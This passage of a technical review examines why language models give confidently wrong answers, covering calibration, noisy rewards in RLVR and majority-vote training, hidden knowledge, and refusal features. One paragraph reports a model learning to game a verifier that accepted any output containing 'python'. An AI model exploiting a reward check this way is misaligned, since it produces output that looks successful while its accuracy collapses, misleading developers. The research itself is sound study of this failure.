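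Later work has focused on how models express confidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) observes that when models write their confidence as a number in text, they use only a handful of values in practice. Gradients can't pass through the sampled number, so training can adjust it only through a single overall reward. Computing confidence from the model with a differentiable function avoids this problem, and both accuracy and calibration improved in the two domains tested. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) uses the gap between predicted and actual success as a training signal, and reports gains in performance and calibration on single questions and on a multi-turn task.

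It is less clear whether calibration reduces accuracy. In Damani and colleagues' work, accuracy on HotpotQA fell by about one point. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* found that existing calibration methods lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy.

### False answers from current models

Developers now report hallucination rates for new models, but the figures depend heavily on how they measure them. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its launch post first gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI changed these to 2% and 9.4% within hours and continued to revise the metric. Astra's rate was much lower than Sol's in both versions. OpenAI said it had made fixes so the numbers would reflect its best estimate of performance.

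Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an independent test of factual recall launched in October 2026, separates wrong answers from abstentions. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. Together, these figures show how readily a model guesses, though neither measures its confidence.

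Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. It therefore got about 22% of the questions wrong and left only about 10% unanswered or partly answered. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and about 5% wrong. Roughly one in four of the answers Claude gave was wrong, compared with one in fourteen of Gemini's.

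A model can also have a low hallucination rate because it answers very few questions. On the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters that presumably declined nearly every question.

The ranking of the two leading models depends on the penalty for errors. With no penalty, Claude leads Gemini by about 9 points. With a penalty of 3 for each error, which corresponds to a threshold of 75%, Claude would score about 2 and Gemini about 45. With a penalty of 9, Claude would score −130 and Gemini about 17.

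## What happens when reinforcement learning rewards wrong answers?

A right-or-wrong reward can make a model overconfident even when every reward is correct. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), some rewards are incorrect because the stored answer is wrong or because the verifier, the program that checks responses against that answer, makes a mistake. Either error can cause training to reward a false answer and make the model more likely to repeat it.

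### How a wrong stored answer changes a model

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12, but the stored answer is 14. GRPO, the RLVR algorithm introduced in the previous section, samples eight responses. Five end in 12, two in 14 and one in 15. Only the two ending in 14 match the stored answer, so they get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each response ending in 14 therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and every other response, including the five correct ones, has an advantage of −0.58.

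GRPO then makes the responses with positive advantages more likely and the rest less likely. If we give each answer a single logit, one step changes the logit of answer i by

Δz(i) = (η/G) · (sum of the advantages of the samples with answer i)

where G is the number of samples and η is the step size. The table shows two steps with η at 1, assuming that the second group of samples matches the updated probabilities.

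| Answer | Samples | First change in logit | Starting probability | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (true) | 5 | −0.36 | 62.5% | 46.5% | 28.7% |
| 14 (stored) | 2 | +0.43 | 25.0% | 41.1% | 61.2% |
| 15 | 1 | −0.07 | 12.5% | 12.4% | 10.2% |

After two steps, the false answer is the model's most likely one. Real training steps push in the same direction but are much smaller, because GRPO clips large changes in a token's probability and many developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

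Reinforcement learning could reinforce 14 only because the model sometimes wrote it. Supervised fine-tuning on this label would raise the probability of 14 even if the model had never given that answer. In GRPO, the question has no effect unless some response matches the stored answer. In eight samples, an answer with a probability of 25% has a 90% chance of appearing at least once, while an answer with a probability of 1% has an 8% chance.

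Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label active if the model can produce it and inactive otherwise. Active labels are the more likely source of confident errors because they reward mistakes the model already makes. Inactive labels also do harm, partly by wasting data. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of inactive labels from 10% to 50%, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on six mathematics tests fell from 44.5% to 36.1%.

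### When wrong answers die out and when they take over

Verifiers make other errors too. They reject correct answers in unexpected formats, and they accept faulty programs that happen to pass the tests. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out when such errors only slow learning and when they reverse it. Their model depends on one number:

J = TPR − FPR

The true-positive rate, TPR, is the share of right responses that the verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of wrong responses that it accepts. J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong responses equally often. If p is the total probability that the model gives to wrong answers on a question, GRPO changes it at the rate

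dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, √(q(1 − q)), where q = TPR − J·p is the share of responses the verifier accepts. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. Each case in the table starts at p = 50% and uses η = 1.

| Right responses accepted | Wrong responses accepted | J | Initial rate of change in p | Result |
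|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | −0.125 | p falls to 10% after 5.3 units of time |
| 90% | 30% | 0.6 | −0.077 | p falls to 10% after 9.3 units |
| 40% | 60% | −0.2 | +0.025 | p rises to 90% after 33 units |

In the second case, the verifier rewards almost a third of wrong responses, but wrong answers still disappear, only more slowly. In the third, wrong answers come to dominate. When Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python with simulated verifier errors, accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

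The theory leaves out clipping and the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and it assumes that training runs forever. With a fixed amount of training, slower learning produces a worse model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that the Python model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, although the theory gives both cases the same J.

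J can also differ from question to question. In the first example, the verifier accepts none of the correct 12s and two of the three wrong responses, so J is −0.67 for that question, though it could still be well above zero for the dataset as a whole. Because p combines all wrong answers, it can be high without the model being confident in any one of them. But when the stored answer is wrong, training rewards only that one false answer, and the model's probability concentrates on it.

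### The dispute over wrong labels

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by up to 24 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, after training on labels that were all supposedly wrong. The model gained 29.1 points with correct labels and 21.4 with random rewards. Also in 2025, Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions. It still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. These results suggested that label quality hardly matters in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

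In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked the labels that Shao's group had used, which were answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that hadn't matched the reference answers. In a random sample of 20, eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had missed that two expressions were equal. Zhu and Kang then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem and compared the labels with these lists, using a symbolic checker followed by a second model. They removed 16.4% of the labels, which left 12,769 problems. Finally, they checked 100 examples by hand and found no mistakes.

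The same model was trained again on the remaining labels. With fully wrong labels, it scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME competition problems and 8.5 lower on AMC problems than it did with clean data. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box, so much of the earlier gain may have come from learning the answer format. When allowed several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than it had before training.

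Since the wrong labels were the model's own mistakes, it could easily reproduce them. The average reward during training was 149% higher than on clean data, and the entropy of the model's next-token predictions was 9% lower on average. The lower entropy shows that the model was more certain across everything it wrote, but it doesn't measure how much probability the model gave to particular false answers.

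The damage grew with the share of wrong labels, from an average loss of 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. Using random whole numbers as labels did more damage than using the model's own mistakes, and left the model below its starting level. This is surprising because a random number should rarely match any response. One possible reason is that a lone match among 16 samples gets an advantage of 3.87, so a few chance matches could have a large effect.

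Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human errors in training data for turning questions into SQL database queries. They took 600 training examples from BIRD, a popular dataset, and found 372 that needed correction. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower in accuracy after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones. The researchers used a corrected test set, so errors in the test answers don't explain the gap. The experiment didn't measure confidence.

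A month later, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) reached a milder conclusion in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They trained models on 2,048 problems, replacing some labels with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% wrong labels, test performance stayed close to the result with clean labels in most of the seven combinations of model and subject. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong labels. At 50%, performance declined for Llama models in both subjects and for Qwen on problems about graphs (networks of points and links).

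### Why the results differ

One reason is the type of noise. Lv's group reversed rewards, while Zhu and Kang used wrong answers that stayed the same throughout training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) also reversed rewards in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, using a coding task with unit tests. Each time a problem came up, they made a new choice of which rewards to reverse. If they reversed the rewards for a whole group of responses with probability e, the expected advantage was 1 − 2e times the correct one. At e = 20%, 60% of the signal remained, and the noise didn't consistently reward the same mistake.

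In these tests, Qwen3-8B stayed within 1 point of its clean score at noise rates up to 20%. It lost 2.0 points at 30% and much more at 40% and above. The estimates are rough, since the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

The effect of errors also depends on whether they hit single responses or whole groups. At a 10% noise rate, reversing the rewards for single responses lowered Qwen3-8B's best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while reversing them for whole groups lowered it only to 0.891. If all eight responses to a problem are correct and the verifier wrongly rejects all of them, nothing changes. If it rejects only one, that response gets an advantage of −2.65, and training makes a correct answer less likely.

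Zhu and Kang used the model's own mistakes as labels, as did Rahman and colleagues, so the type of noise doesn't explain why they differ. At low noise rates, they may disagree mostly about what counts as a small loss. A result 1.5 points below the clean result can look close to it on a graph, but Zhu and Kang count that loss as evidence that no noise level is safe. Rahman and colleagues also kept only problems that the model answered correctly in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, so the model could sometimes solve each one.

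Yang and colleagues offer a reason why correct answers can survive wrong labels. With half the labels wrong, their model's most common answer at first became more accurate on correctly and wrongly labeled problems alike, and the mislabeled ones fell behind later. This resembles the early phase in which image classifiers predict the true labels of mislabeled pictures. Correctly labeled problems improve the model's general method, which also helps on the mislabeled ones. In a simplified analysis, the correct answer keeps gaining as long as the share of wrong labels is below

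γG_c / (γG_c + G_n)

G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on clean and noisy problems, and γ measures how much a step on a clean problem helps the correct answer on a noisy one. If G_c and G_n are equal, the limit is 50% when γ is 1 and 33% when γ is 0.5.

This could explain why the effect depends on the model and the subject. A model with extensive mathematical pretraining may apply more of what it learns from one problem to others. When Rahman and colleagues trained on only eight mathematics problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came close to its maximum reward after 55 steps and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after 302. Qwen nevertheless improved far more on new problems. Llama's reward during training was nearly the same at every noise level, which suggests that it memorized wrong answers as easily as right ones. Its written reasoning often did not support its answers.

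Qwen's results may also be inflated by test problems that appeared in its training data. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the remainder 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Random rewards might therefore have led the model to reproduce solutions it had already seen. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found gains from random rewards in other model families as well, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

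Some verifier errors are much worse than wrong labels because a model can trigger them on every question. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studies verifiers that consistently misjudge outputs with a certain property. In one of its arithmetic experiments, training with a verifier that accepted any response containing "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. A model trained this way learns a trick that earns reward, which is different from becoming sure of a particular false answer.

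### Training on the model's own majority answer

When the right answers aren't known, a model can supply its own. In 2025, Zuo and colleagues introduced test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which samples many responses to a question, treats the most common answer as correct and rewards every response that matches it.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves that rewarding the majority answer drives the probability of the first majority answer toward 100%, provided that it stays the majority and that each step raises its probability. Fully optimizing for one round of rewards multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the previous version of the model. With β at 1, an answer that starts at 40% would reach 64% after one full round, 83% after two and 93% after three, though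 real updates move only part of the way each time. The proof does not depend on whether the majority answer is correct, so a false one also ends up with a semantic confidence near 100%.

Taking more samples doesn't make a majority vote more reliable if the model favors the wrong answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this bias from random sampling error. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. The majority is wrong about 21% of the time with 15 samples and about 5% with 65. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong 79% of the time with 15 samples and 95% with 65.

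He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, majority-vote training did at least as well as training on the true answers. Then agreement among the samples kept rising while accuracy fell. Adjusting the training settings delayed the collapse, but even the most stable run collapsed after about 1,000 steps. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) provides good evidence that wrong majority answers cause the collapse, because performance remained stable when the experimenters ignored the questions that produced them.

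Average accuracy can rise even when training makes a model worse at many problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai et al., 2026) tracked each problem separately in three models. Accuracy fell on 21.6% of the problems, and the models learned to solve only 0.7% that they couldn't before. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on 53.8% of MATH-500 problems, yet its average score rose from 43.9% to 52.1% because it became more consistent on problems it could already solve. Qwen3-4B got worse on only 0.8%.

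Lin and colleagues also observed probability moving away from correct answers. While Llama's majority answers were still changing between steps, 41.1% of its samples were correct. Once the majorities had settled, only 3.3% were, and the model rarely recovered on problems where the majority answer was wrong. These shares come from repeated samples, so they come close to measuring semantic confidence.

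### Rewarding the model's own certainty

Another approach directly rewards a model's confidence. One version, called self-certainty, gives a higher reward the further the model's next-token probabilities are from an even spread over the vocabulary. Others reward low entropy or a high probability for the whole response.

He et al. trained a model on each of 25 problems separately, using the average log-probability of its own tokens as the reward. On three problems, training changed whether the model's most probable answer was correct. On the other 22, the model became more certain of the answer it already preferred, whether or not that answer was correct. This is the clearest evidence that such rewards produce confident errors, although the study tested only one small model.

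On the full dataset, rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy led to repetitive text. Training that rewarded self-certainty deteriorated more slowly in these runs, but it collapsed in every setting in Rahman and colleagues' longer runs.

### When agreement helps

Majority-vote training can still produce large gains. In *CoRE*, Mehrish and Vascon (2026) found an average improvement of 20.4 points over untrained models across seven models and five tests. Zuo's group raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%.

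These gains are possible partly because a wrong label can still produce mostly correct rewards. Suppose two of eight responses share a wrong answer and the other six each give a different wrong answer. The majority label is false, but six of the eight responses correctly receive no reward. In Zuo's experiment, only 37% of the majority labels were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. However, the remaining errors are mostly the harmful kind, which reward wrong answers. *TRUER* (2026) found that these made up 82% of the reward errors in the last part of one MATH-500 run.

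The amount of training data also matters. He and colleagues saw no collapse with 128 or fewer problems, but consistent collapse with 512 or more. In a more extreme test, they chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers was right and agreement among its answers was still increasing, yet accuracy on other competition problems improved. The model apparently became confidently wrong about those 32 problems without much effect on the rest of its behavior, so a developer who looked only at the test scores would have missed the errors.

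### Remedies for wrong rewards

If a verifier's error rates are known, a developer can correct for them on average by replacing each reward r with (r − FPR)/J, where FPR is the fraction of wrong responses the verifier accepts and J is the fraction of right responses it accepts minus FPR. For the verifier that accepts 90% of right responses and 30% of wrong ones, an acceptance counts as 1.17 and a rejection as −0.5, so the average reward is 1 for right responses and 0 for wrong ones. GRPO's normalization would cancel this correction, so the developer has to apply it after normalizing. The correction also becomes erratic when J is close to zero.

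A related method needs only the rate of false rejections. Gupta and Joshi report that it raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the simulated errors depended on the answer's format, but added only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers. Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rates and tested it alongside four other improved algorithms on data with 50% wrong labels. None was consistently better than plain GRPO, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on clean data. The correction assumes that errors are equally likely on every question, but wrong stored answers make J zero or negative on some questions and leave it at 1 on others.

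Yang and colleagues instead correct the labels during training. Their method replaces a label with the model's majority answer if that answer has stayed the same over time and its share of the samples is growing. With 50% inactive labels, this raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score from 36.1% to 44.9%. Averaged over all noise levels, the gain on mathematics tests was 3.6 points for inactive labels and 3.9 for active ones. But a wrong answer that meets both conditions could also replace a correct label.

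Better training before reinforcement learning can make a model less sensitive to noisy labels. Rahman and colleagues further pretrained Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuned it on worked reasoning. The resulting model improved under RLVR even when 70% of the labels were wrong, while the standard instruction-tuned version did not.

In majority-vote training, Lin and colleagues reduce the reward while the majority answer keeps changing, give a small reward to common minority answers and often skip problems that look stuck. In Llama, this cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%. Wang and colleagues make smaller updates when the vote is close. Their method matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons. They acknowledge that it addresses only unlucky samples, because it cannot distinguish a decisive false majority from a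 reliable one.

Detecting a false majority requires information from outside the model, though a small amount can help a lot. Gupta and Joshi report that true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the experimenters chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. In another experiment, the model was rewarded only when the proof checker Lean confirmed the majority answer. The average score was 35.40, close to the 35.56 from training on true answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tool to check responses and gives more weight to the votes that pass. Only 25% to 39% of the answers its verifier accepted were right, but the weighted vote beat a plain majority vote in all 15 comparisons. Discarding every response the verifier rejected made the results worse.

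## Does the model hold the right answer when it confidently gives a wrong one?

Mistral-7B, a small open model, can correctly place the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but it answered the Pacific Ocean when the prompt began with an instruction to keep every reply "grounded in facts and precision". In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) studied errors of this kind, where a model gets a question wrong under one prompt after answering it correctly under another.

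A user who sees only "Pacific Ocean" can't tell what caused the error. The model may have learned a falsehood from its training text, never learned where the trench is, or stored the right answer and failed to retrieve it. Better training text would correct a learned falsehood. If the fact is missing, a developer can add data, use a larger model, or train the model to abstain. If the model already stores the answer, more data may add little, and the developer should look for training methods or prompts that make the answer easier to retrieve.

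### Errors on questions the model can answer

*HACK* extends *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, the source of the hydrogen gas example in the first section, and both studies test knowledge in the same way. The researchers put three sample questions and answers before each question, then recorded the model's most probable answer and five more sampled at a temperature of 0.5. A question counted as known if all six answers matched the dataset's answer, and as unknown if none did. In *HACK*, which used the common question sets TriviaQA and Natural Questions, about two thirds of the TriviaQA questions and a third of the Natural Questions counted as known for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Only 3% to 5% of questions fell between known and unknown.

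The researchers then put new text before the known questions. In the earlier study, Simhi and colleagues used the child's request for help and a story, with deliberate spelling mistakes, about a student named Bob who only needs to pass a hard test. *HACK* added instructions to be truthful, various personas, and 56 prompts that resemble ordinary requests.

With the new text, the models got 4% to 6% of the known questions from TriviaQA wrong, and 7% to 14% of those from Natural Questions. Instructions to be truthful did nearly as much harm as the other prompts.

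The researchers measured the models' certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. Depending on the model, question set and measure, 9% to 43% of the errors under ordinary-looking prompts were made with high certainty. For Mistral-7B, by first-token probability, the share was 18% on TriviaQA and 40% on Natural Questions, or roughly 1% and 4% of all the questions whose answers it held. Neither study measured stated confidence.

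*HACK* names four categories of error:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the right answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Model doesn't know it | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

"Uninformed guess" covers both common myths the model has learned and answers it has invented, which need different remedies. In either case, the model can be highly certain and wrong six times out of six.

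To check that the knowledge test reflects a real difference inside the models, Simhi and colleagues used steering. They computed the average difference between a model's internal activations for right and wrong answers, then added it while the model was answering. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of those on unknown ones. This is good evidence that the two groups of errors differ, but most errors on known questions remained, so steering can't reveal the cause of any particular error.

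### How the threshold and the prompt affect the result

The researchers' cut-off for high certainty is the one that best separates right answers from wrong ones, so it depends on the proportion of each. Suppose a cut-off of 0.5 leaves 40% of wrong answers above it and 10% of right answers below it, while a cut-off of 0.8 leaves 15% of wrong answers above it and 25% of right answers below it. With 100 answers of each kind, 0.8 is better because it misclassifies 40 answers instead of 50. With 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, 0.5 is better because it misclassifies 130 instead of 240. The share of wrong answers that count as highly certain then rises from 15% to 40%, although the model is the same.

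Both studies used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which gave a stricter cut-off than the natural mix would have. Even so, the cut-off could be as low as a first-token probability of 0.5. In the earlier study, about 20% of Mistral-7B's errors reached that level after the child's request. For the instruction-tuned version of the model, about 20% of errors had a probability of at least 0.9. The instruction-tuned result is much stronger evidence of confident errors, and it fits the loss of calibration that other researchers found after instruction tuning.

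The knowledge test is also easier to pass than it looks. Suppose a model gives the right one-word answer a probability of 70% and a wrong one 30%. At a temperature of 0.5, the right answer's probability rises to 84%, so all five samples are right about 43% of the time. For some "known" questions, a wrong answer may therefore have already been fairly likely, and a small change in the prompt could make it the most likely answer.

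The errors varied a great deal between prompts. Of the questions on which a given model made errors under at least one of two types of prompt, 29% to 47% produced errors under both. Highly certain errors were more stable than others. In the earlier study, with certainty measured by first-token probability, the overlap between highly certain errors after the child's request and after the Bob story was 18% to 36%, compared with 3% to 13% for random groups of errors of the same size. These errors are therefore not just noise, though most still depended on the prompt.

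The researchers designed the prompts to cause errors, so the rates don't show how often such errors occur in normal use.

### Recognizing a fact before recalling it

A model can fail to produce an answer that it would recognize. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied when these two abilities develop by teaching models 150 invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They used two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The training data stated each fact in ten different ways and contained no questions. After each pass through the data, the researchers asked the models to name the cure, to confirm the right one and to reject a wrong one.

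Every model learned to recognize right answers before it could recall them. For a time, models could judge proposed answers well above chance but almost never produced the right answer themselves. This gap usually closed with more training, but it persisted in the smaller Phi-4 model. The training loss fell steadily, so a developer who watched only the loss wouldn't have seen the gap open or close.

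The researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts. Recall collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and settled at a higher level. This fits the earlier evidence that fine-tuned models retain some answers they no longer give.

A model that recognizes an answer as correct may also accept a contradictory one. When Davidson and colleagues changed the answer in all the training sentences for a fact, the models began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one.

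GPT 5.4 showed a similar gap between recall and recognition on real facts. For basketball games played around 2013, it gave the right final score about 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If it were asked separately about a right and a wrong score for the same game, it would accept only the right one about 70% of the time, only the wrong one about 2% of the time, and both or neither in the remaining cases.

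All these figures measure accuracy. They show that a model can hold information it fails to produce, but not how confident it is in the answer it gives instead.

### Right answers that sampling never finds

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) has the clearest single example of a confident error by a model that also holds the right answer. The researchers asked Gemma-2-9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, and the model gave "BMW" an answer probability of 0.76. BMW makes an engine called the B58, so this may be another case of a frequent fact overshadowing a rarer one.

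The researchers scored each candidate answer in several ways. In one, they asked the model whether the answer was correct and recorded the probability it assigned to "True". In another, they used a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right.

| Answer | Correct? | Answer probability | Probability of "True" | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
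| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

They define knowledge of a question as

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

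Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight right-wrong pairs. K is 3/8 for answer probability, 5/8 for the probability of "True" and 8/8 for the probe. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has *hidden knowledge* when a score based on its internal activations gives a higher average K than any score based on its output probabilities.

The study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. On average, the probe's K was 40% higher than that of the best output-based score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

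They also sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and on 56% of the questions all 1,000 were wrong. When they added the right answer to the candidates, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer on 9% of all questions, even though the model had never produced it. That fell to 7.2% when they counted only right answers with a probability below 1%. An answer with a probability of 0.3% would appear at least once in 1,000 samples about 95% of the time, so more sampling is unlikely to recover most of these answers.

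Because even 1,000 samples can miss a stored answer, *HACK*'s six-sample test probably counts some questions as unknown when the model has stored the answer. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Even when a probe picks the right answer from a list, the model may not have been able to use that information. Choosing from a list is easier than recalling an answer, and a weak association may be enough. The 9% figure also isn't a rate of confident errors, because it combines questions on which the model kept repeating one wrong answer with questions on which its wrong answers varied.

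### Stored facts that some questions don't reach

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for stored facts in larger models without access to their internal activations. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the answer and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question. To test recall, they removed the article and asked four questions, such as two about where Oasis played its first gig and two about which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The model attempted each question eight times and passed if more than half of its graded answers were right.

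GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they still failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. Storage depended strongly on model size, rising from 15% of the facts in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 77% in the largest. In larger models, a greater share of the errors were failures of recall.

The stricter standard for recall exaggerates the gap between stored and recalled facts. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as recalled only if it answers all four questions correctly. If a model had an independent 95% chance of success on each test and question, it would appear to store 99.8% of the facts but recall only 81%.

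Some facts are harder to recall than others, and different standards don't explain why. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. Among the stored facts, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Most models also did worse on questions that reversed the order in the article, although reversed questions were no harder when the models could choose from a list. Hu and colleagues also found that models often answered questions about pairs of scientists incorrectly even though they held the deciding facts.

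Written reasoning helped models correctly state 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had missed, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. This suggests that reasoning mainly helps models retrieve stored facts. Davidson and colleagues found no meaningful gain in recall from more reasoning, but they compared different amounts of reasoning, so most of the benefit may come from the first few steps. The sports scores and share prices they tested also have few related facts that could serve as reminders.

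Calderon and colleagues measured only whether answers were right, so their results don't distinguish a model that gives eight different wrong answers to a question from one that gives the same wrong answer eight times.

### When a familiar name switches off refusal

Sometimes the model lacks the right answer but responds anyway because the name in the question is familiar. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how this happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Internal features that lead the model to decline are active by default. When a question contains a familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" feature suppresses them and the model answers. When the name is unfamiliar, such as Michael Batkin, the features stay active and the model responds that it lacks the information.

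The researchers tested this by activating the "known answer" features or suppressing the features that produce refusals. With either change, the model quite consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess.

The same thing can happen without intervention if the model recognizes a name but lacks the fact. For example, Claude attributed a famous image-recognition paper to Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who didn't co-write it. For a less familiar researcher, it answered that it couldn't name a paper.

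Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found similar signals in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). They counted a player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, to find features that were active almost only for one group. The "unknown" feature was active for altered names such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

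Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat version of the smaller Gemma model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Removing that feature from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals, while strengthening the "known" feature reduced them only slightly. The features came from the base model, so later training seems to have used a signal that already existed.

These features also affect recall. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced the model's attention to the name, even when the name was familiar, and strengthening the "known" feature increased it. This suggests how a model could fail to retrieve a stored fact. However, Ferrando and colleagues used changes about twice the size of the model's normal activations, so natural effects may be weaker.

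The experiments explain why a model answers when it should abstain, but they don't show how much probability it assigns to the answer it invents.

### What uncertainty measures miss

Many methods for catching hallucinations withhold an answer when the model's token probabilities are low or its sampled answers disagree. These methods can catch most errors overall and still miss nearly all the confident ones. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and is highly certain in 20 of them. A detector that catches 72 of the other 80 but only 2 of these 20 catches 74% of all errors and 10% of the confident ones.

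Simhi and colleagues found that uncertainty-based methods detected errors well in general but did much worse on highly certain errors about known facts. This is partly by definition, since the researchers selected those errors for their certainty. It is still a practical problem, because lowering the detector's tolerance for uncertainty enough to catch them would also withhold many correct answers.

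Asking the question in a different context is more promising than sampling the same prompt again, because many of the errors in both studies disappeared under another prompt. Asking the model to check its own answer is less reliable. In the Volvo example, Gemma gave "True" a probability of 94% for BMW and rated "BMW Group" as highly as "Volvo Buses".

Probes did better in *HACK*, where one trained to detect wrong answers was almost as good on highly certain errors as on others. When highly certain errors made up 65% of its training examples, its results on them improved to 1% to 5% above existing methods. A probe trained on one type of prompt also worked nearly as well on the others. But developers need access to the model's activations to use a probe. They also have to train it on that model's own errors, because any two models in *HACK* shared only 9% to 16% of their errors on questions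 that both could answer.

Neither a new prompt nor a probe can recover an answer the model never stored. If the model has learned a falsehood instead of the fact, it may give the same wrong answer however the question is worded, so the safest way to find the error is to check the answer against an outside source.
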